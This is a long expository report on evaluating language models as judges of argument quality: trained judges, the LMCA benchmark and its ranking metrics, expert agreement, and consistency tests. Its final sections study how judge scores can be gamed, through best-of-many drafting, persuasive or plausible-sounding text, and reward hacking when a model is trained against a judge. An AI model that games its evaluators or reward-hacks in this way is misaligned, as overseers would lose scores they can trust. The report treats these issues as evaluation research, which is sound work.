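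A model can be given a rubric that describes good judgment or trained on examples of it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports an attempt to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on LMCA's expert ratings.

The experts had given scores with few comments. Training a model to reason like them would have required the experts to write out their reasoning for every critique, which takes much longer than scoring. The researchers instead had the model score critiques without writing out any reasoning. It read the position, the critique and the rubric, and answered with one digit from 0 to 9. The critique's score was the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This method takes a single step and gives the same score every time.

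The model is judged by how well it ranks critiques of the same position. Each pair it puts in the wrong order adds the difference between the expert's two scores to the error, and the total is divided by the number of all pairs, including those in the right order. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model reverses only the first two. The error is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Reversing two critiques with very different scores, such as 0.8 and 0.1, adds much more to the error than reversing two with similar scores. When Cooper and colleagues used this measure on LMCA, random scores had an average error of 0.173.

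In a small test, removing the reasoning raised the untrained Qwen model's error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. The increase was larger for Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.050 to 0.065. Opus's probabilities are not available, so the researchers approximated its direct score by averaging eight ratings on a scale from 0 to 99.

The next problem was how to tell the model what a good answer looks like. If training rewarded only the right expected value, the model could cheat. It could score 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, even though it would then consider the critique either worthless or excellent. The researchers instead gave it a target probability for every digit, following a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on the expert's rating r:

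target for digit k ∝ exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

σ sets the width of the curve. For example, if the rating is 3 and σ is 1, the target is about 40% for the digit 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, and 5% each for 1 and 5. Training moves the model's probabilities closer to these targets. It therefore penalizes small errors much less than large ones, which makes sense because the expert's rating is uncertain.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a separate model on each split, making three passes through the training data. All five models ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model. Training closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which had the advantage of reasoning in full three times about each critique. The trained models often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

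Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one split, the researchers looked at 100 test critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained model's average score | Scored at least 0.9 before training | Scored at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

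The untrained model overrated both groups, especially the critiques written by language models. It may have rated fluent, confident writing too highly. These critiques may also have been unusually deceptive, because LMCA used LLM judges to help choose which ones to include. The counts are also small, since 29% of 58 critiques is about 17 and 10% of 42 is about four.

A model could learn to reject such critiques by their style without understanding why they fail. To test this, the researchers had the models score reworded versions of the test critiques. The trained models kept their advantage, and a reworded critique usually got nearly the same score as the original, so the models had not simply memorized wording from the training data.

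The test doesn't prove that the models followed the arguments, because other superficial clues can survive rewording, such as how many points a critique makes or what kind of objection it raises. The untrained model was the one that overrated worthless critiques, yet its scores also barely changed when the critiques were reworded. The test can therefore rule out one kind of failure, but passing it is little evidence that a model is a good judge.

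The researchers also translated the critiques into Mandarin. Scores stayed similar but varied more, and on two of the five splits the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Part of the reason may be that training stopped too early. On one split, the researchers went through the training data twelve times instead of three:

| Ranking error on that split | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
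|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training cut the English error by about half, compared with a third for the shorter training. It used only 262 critiques instead of 343, because the researchers set some aside to monitor progress. Results from a single split could be due to luck, but they suggest that training can do more than the main experiment showed.

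Collecting a few hundred expert ratings is feasible for an organization but takes more time than most individuals have. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so 343 ratings would take roughly 30 to 85 hours. Evaluators with less time can reuse LMCA, a dataset that Cooper and colleagues share on request.

Experts can also provide training data by comparing texts instead of scoring them. Licht and colleagues trained small models on pairs of texts, using the Bradley–Terry formula to reward them for giving a higher score to the text that people preferred. After 2,000 pairs, one model ranked texts about as well as the largest models they had prompted, with roughly a hundredth of the parameters. For grandstanding, the hardest of the three qualities to measure, 500 pairs were enough.

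A trained judge typically fails by learning something that merely correlates with quality in its training data. In LMCA, the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, and those written by language models are disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well by guessing who wrote each critique. A judge can also learn its raters' opinions. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique in LMCA, and the correctness scores depend partly on the rater's own views. Two judges trained on experts from the opposite clusters in Field's survey could give quite different scores to the same critique of AI risk, and neither score would reveal the expert assumptions behind it.

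### Combining judges and viewpoints

An evaluator can combine the verdicts of several judges. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time about which of two critiques is better, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and the evaluator will have paid three times as much for the same accuracy.

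Language models seem to make many of the same mistakes as each other. In Ocampo and colleagues' experiment, the scores of the two best models, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, correlated at about 0.83 with each other but at less than 0.5 with the crowd's scores.

Some judges are also more reliable than others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who can we trust?* that methods for combining judges usually treat them as equally reliable. They propose a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also estimates how well each judge distinguishes good texts from bad ones. But if an evaluator estimates this only from the judges' own answers, a group of judges that all favor confident writing could look the most reliable.

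A single model can also imitate several readers. Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, trained a small model to generate four suitable personas for each argument. For an argument that banning marijuana violates people's right to choose what they put in their bodies, the personas were a legal scholar, a public health expert, a sociologist and an economist. Speaking as each persona in turn, the model lists the argument's strengths and weaknesses and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 9, which an added component refines into a decimal. The four scores for this argument ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 and averaged 0.763, compared with the crowd's score of 0.755.

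On the larger of two IBM datasets, the method had a Pearson correlation of 0.641 with crowd ratings, compared with 0.620 for the same system without personas. On the smaller one, the figures were 0.535 and 0.508. These are modest gains for a method that needs five answers per argument, one to create the personas and four to score it. A fixed set of personas did nearly as well as personas chosen for each argument. All versions ranked poor arguments less accurately than good ones, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a shortage of poor arguments in the training data.

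The personas' separate scores deserve less trust than their average. The economist and sociologist personas were both trained to predict the average rating of the whole crowd. The datasets contain no information about the raters' backgrounds, so Jin and colleagues could not check whether real economists would agree with the simulated one. A model could easily play a safety researcher and a skeptical engineer judging an argument about AI risk, but their scores would only be the model's predictions of what such people would say.

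Evaluators can also divide the judgment by aspect of quality instead of by reader. In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025) had GPT-4o rate arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus on all 15 of its quality dimensions in one answer. The scores changed substantially with the order of the dimensions in the prompt, so the researchers averaged the results from three different orders. For the older GPT-3.5, this raised agreement with the experts on overall quality from an alpha of 0.16 to 0.35. GPT-4o reached 0.48, slightly above the crowd workers' 0.43.

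The next test used longer arguments from ProCon.org, a website that presents both sides of controversial questions and links to its sources. GPT-4o's judgments were closer to people's when it rated the evidence first. Alpha was 0.18 when it gave only a quality score, and 0.43 when it also rated how relevant each source was and how well the sources supported the argument.

Rating each source separately was essential. In one test, about half of the documents the model received were relevant. The researchers then replaced half of the set with random documents, which left only about 10% relevant. A judge that gave the whole set a single relevance score lowered it only from 0.92 to 0.91. A judge that rated the documents one by one estimated that 55% were relevant before the change and 17% after. A policy brief on AI risk might cite dozens of incident reports and forecasts, and a single score for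 its evidence could hide how many of them are irrelevant.

Even the detailed judges had trouble with small differences. Dhole and colleagues replaced some sentences in the arguments with false ones that contradicted the sources. The judges' scores fell when the researchers replaced many sentences, but did not reliably differ between arguments with a few false sentences and arguments with slightly more. They conclude that prompted judges cannot yet reliably assess overall quality or how well an argument's sources support it. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

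### Choosing a method

The number of arguments often decides the matter. For 100 critiques of the same position, the methods need very different numbers of answers from a model:

| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| One digit per critique, from a trained or untrained model | 100 |
| Rubric with written reasoning, averaged over three runs | 300 |
| Four personas chosen for each critique | 500 |
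| Pairwise, 20 comparisons per critique, both orders | 2,000 |
| Pairwise, every pair, both orders | 9,900 |

Comparing every pair of ten critiques takes only 90 answers and is a reasonable way to decide which to read first. For thousands of public comments, scoring each one separately is the practical choice, preferably with scores weighted by probability if the model's probabilities are available. An evaluator can then use a slower method on the comments near the top. With just two briefs, a ranking adds little, and it is better to have a model apply the rubric to each objection and then check its reasons.

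Length matters because most of the evidence comes from short texts. Even the ProCon.org arguments average only about 32 sentences, and none of these studies tested anything as long as a 40-page brief. Pairwise comparison is especially awkward for long documents because the model has to process two at once. It is safer to break a brief into separate arguments, score those, and rate each source on its own.

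The best use of expert ratings depends on how many there are. With none, the only reasonable starting point is a prompted rubric, and an expert should first rate a few dozen arguments to check it. With a few dozen ratings, about five can go into the prompt as worked examples, and the rest should be kept out of it for testing. In Licht and colleagues' tests, five examples raised one small model's correlation with human rankings of fear about immigration from 0.63 to 0.81.

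Training an open-weight model becomes worthwhile once the evaluator has a few hundred ratings. The evaluator should keep all critiques of a given position together, in either the training set or the test set. If the model has already seen good and bad critiques of a position, testing it on that position will overstate how well it judges new ones. If experts disagree sharply about the claim itself, it is better to train or check a judge against each group separately, to see which scores depend on the choice of expert.

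## Checking scores against expert judgment

A model can give an argument the same score every time and still be wrong. Researchers usually check its scores by comparing them with those of people who are good at evaluating arguments. But those people often disagree with each other, so researchers have to measure how much they agree before they can say how well the model is doing.

### Arguments on everyday controversies

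An early study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, used the Dagstuhl corpus, which covers questions such as whether TV is better than books. It compared the ratings of the corpus's three experts with those of 108 undergraduates, who worked from simplified definitions, and those of two language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

Krippendorff's alpha across all 15 quality dimensions was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students. The students' figure is inflated because, when an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. Alpha between experts and students was only 0.25. The two groups seem to have applied somewhat different standards, so a model whose scores closely matched one group's would have to differ from the other's.

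The models were far more consistent. The researchers ran each model several times and treated the runs as separate raters, which tests whether a model's ratings are reliable but not whether they are valid. Alpha between runs was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and as high as 0.99 for PaLM 2, though it fell below 0.8 when PaLM 2 had to explain its ratings.

To compare the models with people, the researchers kept only the arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had rated the same. For overall quality, the experts were unanimous on 134 of 304 arguments. The test therefore left out the arguments that divided the experts, which are the ones an evaluator would most want help with.

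Even on the easier arguments, the results were mixed. PaLM 2 reached an alpha of 0.71 with the experts on whether the language was appropriate. GPT-3.5's alpha was negative, as low as −0.40, on whether the premises were sufficient for the conclusion. This means its ratings disagreed with the experts' more than chance would predict. Sufficiency is the dimension that matters most for a step like the one from "power is useful" to "AI will seek power".

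The study also found that adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, and concluded that models can be valuable extra raters. But PaLM 2's ratings were nearly identical across runs, so they would have matched each other whatever the experts thought. Adding a single PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37.

Both models are long out of date. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 newer ones on 631 whole opening speeches, each about 600 words long, which IBM had collected for Project Debater. The speeches covered 76 topics. Expert debaters had given 152 of them, and automated systems of the time had produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people, who were experienced raters but not experts on the topics, had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech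 for its side.

Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and one, Qwen-2.5-72B, did slightly better. The larger models also tended to rank the speeches much as people did, but they gave lower scores, especially to the automated speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. People may have scored those speeches too high, or the model may have scored them too low, and measuring agreement doesn't show which.

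The choice of statistic can also change which judge looks better. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B because it used each of the five scores about as often as people did. The larger model was better at ranking the speeches, so it is the better choice for an evaluator deciding which briefs to read first.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches and used five of the best judges to score them. All five rated them higher on average than the expert debaters' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so nobody knows whether human raters would have agreed. The judges had done well on transcripts of spoken debates and the output of old systems, but GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure. The judges may have given them higher scores just because of the layout. Someone who checks a judge against expert ratings of human-written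 essays and then uses it on AI-written policy briefs risks getting scores inflated in the same way.

### How LMCA was built

LMCA is a more relevant test for AI risk. Its topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind, and its raters use a rubric to judge how far a critique refutes a position. Cooper and colleagues have described two versions, whose results are not interchangeable.

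| | Paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Written September 2025, posted July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Main measures | Ranking error and weighted loss (lower is better) | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |

In the version the paper describes, 168 positions came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. The researchers wrote 27, language models wrote most of the text of 68, and a few dozen came from other datasets, including transcripts of competitive debates.

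Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, Cooper and colleagues generated a large number, had their best LLM judges score them, and picked those on which the judges disagreed. They added some that the judges had scored highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. A random sample of model-written critiques would probably have been easier to judge, so a model may make more errors on LMCA than it would on ordinary text.

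Raters could not see where a critique came from, except in some early ratings. But they could often guess, because text by language models tends to be recognizable. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the critique, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation. The dataset also keeps the original rating, so researchers can measure how much discussion changed the ratings.

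### Measuring a model's errors

An obvious way to compare a model with an expert is to average the squared differences between their scores. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the best models in 2025 did better on this measure than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3. One reason is that squared error favors cautious scores. Suppose an expert rates every critique 0 or 1, and a model is right 80% of the time. If the model also answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1, the error falls to 0.16, although it is no better at telling which critiques the expert rated 1.

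The paper's main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, avoids this problem by using only the order of the model's scores. As in the training of the Qwen judge, each pair of critiques in the wrong order adds the difference between the expert's two ratings, and a tie adds half the difference. The researchers average the errors over all the pairs for a position, and then over positions. For example, suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model puts only the first two in the wrong order, which adds 0.5, so the average error over the three pairs is about 0.17.

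| Pair | Expert's ratings | Model's ratings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| First and third | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 |

The error for this position is 0.5/3, or about 0.167. A model that gave all three critiques the same score would get (0.25 + 0.4 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.267, and one that completely reversed the expert's order would get 0.533.

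The weighting makes sense because a difference of 0.02 between two expert ratings is probably noise. But the measure ignores how high the scores are. A model that scored the three critiques 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 would also get 0.167, even though it rated a nearly worthless critique as almost perfect. The measure also can't use positions with only one critique, or those whose critiques all got the same rating. Excluding these left 255 positions and 856 pairs.

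 The second measure, the weighted loss, compares the levels of the scores. It adds up the differences between the model's and the expert's scores, with half of the weight on the overall score:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the difference on that item. If the expert finds a critique too unclear to judge, the comparison uses only the clarity and overall scores.

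In the Aunt Dahlia example, Emery Cooper gave the bad critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly gave it 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, but matched her other scores. The model's loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242.

The two measures can disagree about which model is better, as these results from the paper show:

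| Model | Ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Random scores | 0.173 | not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than GPT-5 nano at ranking critiques, but its weighted loss was slightly worse. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was small enough to be due to chance on either measure. Within each company, newer and larger models generally ranked critiques better. Cooper and colleagues had not assumed this would happen, because developers also train models to please users, which could have made them worse critics.

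### How closely the experts agree

A model's loss means little unless we know how well a second expert would do. Three other researchers each rated at least 100 of the critiques that Cooper had rated. The table shows their weighted loss and GPT-5's, both measured against Cooper's first ratings.

| Second expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
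| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three agreed more closely with Cooper than GPT-5 did. GPT-5's loss was about 50% higher than Oesterheld's and about 30% higher than Kastner's. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were "beginning to get close to expert performance", and those models are now more than a year old.

The researchers also tested what happens when experts talk through their disagreements. Four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of these. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their ratings in two meetings, with instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed.

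Before the discussion, the experts' average distance from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 on the weighted loss. Afterward, it was between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169. The comparison somewhat favors the experts because the group's final average included their own final ratings but not GPT-5's.

Many of the initial disagreements arose because raters had read a position differently or had estimated by eye what share of a critique was correct. Others were about how much detail a critic must give to refute something. Three large disagreements remained, one about what a text meant and two about the critiques on freedom and forced relocation described earlier. In nearly all the other cases, the final ratings were within 0.3 of each other. That is still a wide gap, since one rater could think a critique refutes 30% of a position while another thinks it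 refutes 60%.

The test also measured the noise in Cooper's ratings, which make up most of the answer key. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average. After she rechecked most of them before the discussion, with model ratings available for comparison, the distance fell to 0.077. GPT-5's loss on the 52 critiques was 0.206 against her first ratings but 0.169 against the final average, so some of its apparent error was probably noise in the key. Rechecking more ratings could therefore improve the benchmark as much as adding new critiques.

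### Current results

Epoch AI explains that LMCA's score for the August 2026 release is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that reproduced the experts' pattern perfectly would score 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because it would not reproduce the noise in the experts' ratings.

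This ceiling can be higher than the correlation between two experts. Suppose each expert's rating is the right answer plus an independent error. If an ideal judge has a correlation of 0.85 with each expert, the two experts will correlate with each other at only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, because both make errors. A model could therefore correlate with an expert more strongly than a second expert does and still have room to improve.

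The calculation depends on the experts' errors being independent. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, they will agree more, and the estimated ceiling will go up. An ideal judge would then score below the ceiling because it would disagree with the experts where they are wrong.

LMCA counts for 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced with the August release. The other 40% is split evenly between two tests:

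- ACCoRD measures whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behavior or interact with copies of themselves. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling is 91, based on 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests. The index isn't a percentage of arguments judged correctly, and it is only a rough guide to a model's LMCA score. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because even with 100 on both of the other tests it would have needed (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56 to reach 73.6. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85.

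Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. DTBench already had little room left to show improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues update the public leaderboard as new models come out, so 73.6 may no longer be the record.

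General ability imperfectly predicted the results. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other tests but not on this index. An evaluator choosing a judge for AI risk arguments should therefore look specifically at LMCA scores. Anthropic, whose model came first, collaborated on the index and employs two of its six authors. The other four work at Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

 

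### What agreement with experts proves

A high LMCA score means a model rates critiques much as Emery Cooper does. She rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August release. The release has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have a second rating, and at least 782, more than half, were rated by only one person.

The four main raters all work at Redwood Research and developed their standards together. Their agreement shows that people with similar training can apply the rubric consistently, but someone from Field's "controllable tool" cluster might give different ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ with other raters.

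Only a small minority of the critiques in the early dataset were about AI safety or decision theory, though the researchers planned to add more. The published agreement figures combine all topics, so experts could agree well about voting systems and poorly about whether AI will seek power, and the figures would not show the difference.

Critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, so a judge could also score well by recognizing who wrote each critique. Suppose half of the critiques are by models and half by people, and that experts give the first group an average of 0.2 and the second an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. A judge that gave every critique its group's average would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the experts, and so score 45 on LMCA, without evaluating any arguments. The real averages may be closer together, but a judge's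 score would be more convincing if it stayed high when calculated separately for critiques by people and critiques by models.

The raters largely agreed on the strength of the critique mentioned earlier, despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. This is the best evidence that the ratings measure more than the raters' opinions, but it comes from only one of the 52 discussed critiques. A better test would be to recruit raters from both sides of the AI risk debate, record their beliefs, and check whether those beliefs predict their strength ratings.

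Experts can agree much less without a detailed rubric or long discussion. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each side. Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge.

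The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.116). Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as did the study's LLM judges. But the LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked them last.

The graduates were predicting persuasiveness, not rating strength, and two competent arguments for the same side may differ very little. LMCA includes many plainly bad critiques, which makes agreement easier. The legal study therefore doesn't contradict LMCA's results, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to compare two well-written briefs, because agreement on obvious cases is a poor guide to agreement on close ones.

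Two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 of the legal texts and got the same number for only one, because one assistant divided the texts more finely. Raters who disagree about where one argument ends and the next begins may be scoring different things.

A judge's stability needs checking, because a judge that seems hard to sway may be failing to tell the arguments apart. In the same study, this was apparently true of the small model GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. Its verdicts depended least on how skilled the competing advocates were, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, its verdict changed in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

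### When agreement and quality diverge

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that disagrees with people is doing worse. Three trained people and five language models labeled messages that teachers had sent to an AI system, choosing from 72 labels such as "unit planning" and "grading".

The researchers measured agreement as the number of labels two sources shared, divided by the number of labels either used. If one person chooses "grading" and "unit planning" and another chooses only "grading", they share one of two labels, and the score is 0.5. People averaged about 0.52 with each other and models averaged 0.30 with people, so the models did much worse by the usual standard.

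An education researcher who had taken no part in the labeling then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. The researcher had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, choosing the person's labels 265 times and the model's 250 times. The models varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, though that lead could be due to chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won only 37%.

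The people seem to have shared a mistake on some labels. They agreed fairly well about which messages were about English language skills, but the outside expert endorsed that label 30% of the time when only a person had applied it, compared with 61% when only a model had. The people did much better on other labels. In disputed cases, the expert endorsed "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to students' levels) 86% of the time when a person had applied it and 27% when a model had.

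Labeling messages is different from judging arguments, and many of the results for individual labels rest on fewer than 20 cases. The study also used only one outside expert. Liu and colleagues point out that another expert might have sided with the human labelers, so the study shows that agreement does not always indicate quality, but it does not prove that the labelers were wrong.

A similar test would suit LMCA. Philosophers and AI researchers from outside the project could read a critique and two unlabeled assessments of it, one by an LMCA rater and one by a model, and say which assessment is better reasoned. If they often preferred the model's assessment when the rater and the model disagreed, a higher LMCA score would no longer clearly indicate a better judge. Someone would first have to rewrite both assessments in the same style, since readers could otherwise recognize the model's.

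### Testing consistency without an answer key

ACCoRD needs no expert answers because it checks whether a model contradicts itself. For example, the probability that developers will build misaligned AI agents can't be lower than the probability that they will build such agents and the agents will seek power. If one copy of a model puts the first at 30% and another copy puts the second at 40%, at least one must be wrong, whatever happens.

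The dataset has nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about preferences. Language models wrote them and an automated process filtered them. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count toward the index. People still have to decide whether one statement implies another, but that is usually easier than deciding whether either is true.

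Failing these tests is stronger evidence than passing them. A model whose answers about a topic contradict each other is an unreliable guide to that topic, but consistent answers may still be wrong. For instance, a model could satisfy the constraint by answering 50% to both of the questions about misaligned agents, without showing any understanding of AI.

ACCoRD tests a model's beliefs, not its scores for arguments, but the LMCA rubric implies similar constraints on those scores. A critique that attacks two steps of Carlsmith's argument can't be less central than one that attacks only the first of them. Two critiques that give the same reasons should get the same strength score, even if one says that a premise "is false" and the other that it "may be false". An evaluator can write a few dozen such pairs about the topic and test a judge on them before relying on its scores, without finding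 an expert both sides would accept.

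## Testing whether a score can be gamed

A judge that agrees with experts about existing critiques may still misjudge critiques that someone has written to please it. An argument can get an undeserved score in four ways:

- The judge favors a surface feature, such as length, fluency, confidence or jargon. This can happen even if the author never tried to please a judge.
- The author keeps revising the text until the score is high enough.
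- A developer trains a language model to write texts that the judge scores highly.
- One side floods the debate with arguments, so that some get credit by mistake or their sheer number raises a combined score.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. It applies to argument scores even if the judge has no consistent bias. Every judge makes some errors, so an author who picks the highest-scoring draft tends to pick one the judge scored too high.

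Suppose a critique deserves 0.5, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The author produces ten rewordings of the same argument and submits the one that scores best. On average, the submitted version will score 0.65. With a hundred rewordings, it will average 0.75 and will usually outscore a single draft of a better argument that deserves 0.65.

If the drafts make different arguments, picking the one with the highest score improves real quality, but by less than it raises the score. The last two columns below assume that the drafts' real quality also varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

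| Number of drafts | Best score, same argument reworded | Best score, different arguments | What that best-scored argument deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Averaging several runs reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the judge repeats on a certain kind of text. The judge trained on LMCA gave reworded critiques almost the same scores as the originals, so an author would gain little from rewording alone. But authors can also add detail, explanations and formatting.

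### Persuasive language and plausible explanations

*BiasScope* (2026) lists features that LLM judges tend to favor, including apparent precision, extra information, explanations that add nothing, and familiar formatting. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that judges often mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A judge's "strength" score may therefore partly measure how well a critique reads.

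To measure the effect of persuasive language, researchers need texts whose correct score they know. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used math solutions that contained deliberate mistakes. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language, such as a claim that an expert had approved the answer. The added language didn't change the math, so the scores should have stayed the same.

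Persuasion raised the judges' scores for wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. GPT-4o was the least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much less affected, and combining several kinds of persuasion increased the effect. The effect persisted when judges compared solutions in pairs, and warning them reduced it only partly.

The largest increase in the detailed results was from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, equivalent to about 0.06 on LMCA's scale from 0 to 1. This small change could still reverse the order of two similar briefs. Across 24 combinations of judge and problem set, claims of expert approval raised the average score in 18, while appeals to pity raised it in only 7. Hwang and colleagues averaged each technique's effect over only the cases where scores rose, which exaggerates the typical effect.

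Misleading a judge may not require deliberate persuasion. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and classified the answer as right or wrong. The main test used 180 answers, of which 96 were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
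|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and how rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how well it worked. Software that filtered out manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem.

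With a plain explanation, the judges became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but not clearly worse at telling them apart. The average judge accepted about 73 of the 84 right answers instead of 64, and about 67 of the 96 wrong ones instead of 55. Its overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two percentage points.

An LMCA score could hide the same problem. If plausible writing raised every critique's score by 0.2, the correlation with the experts would stay the same, but an evaluator who discards everything below 0.3 would keep critiques that deserve only 0.1. A judge is therefore worth checking separately on critiques that experts rated close to zero.

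The content of the explanations had some effect on the judges. Generic filler that looked like an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the plausible explanations, although Luna did not on a second set of images. When judges were told to decide conservatively, they rejected 25% more wrong answers on average, but one model rejected slightly fewer. An evaluator should therefore test such an instruction on the judge that will do the scoring.

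Padding may raise scores more on other tasks. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of this kind are more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers. Length can also make judges less accurate without raising the scores they give. Sanayei and colleagues found that models given simple instructions ranked short arguments most accurately, and that worked examples reduced the difference in accuracy between short and longer arguments.

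### Training a model against a judge

A model in training can try far more texts than any human author. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "reward hacking" when a model finds unintended ways to earn a high reward in training.

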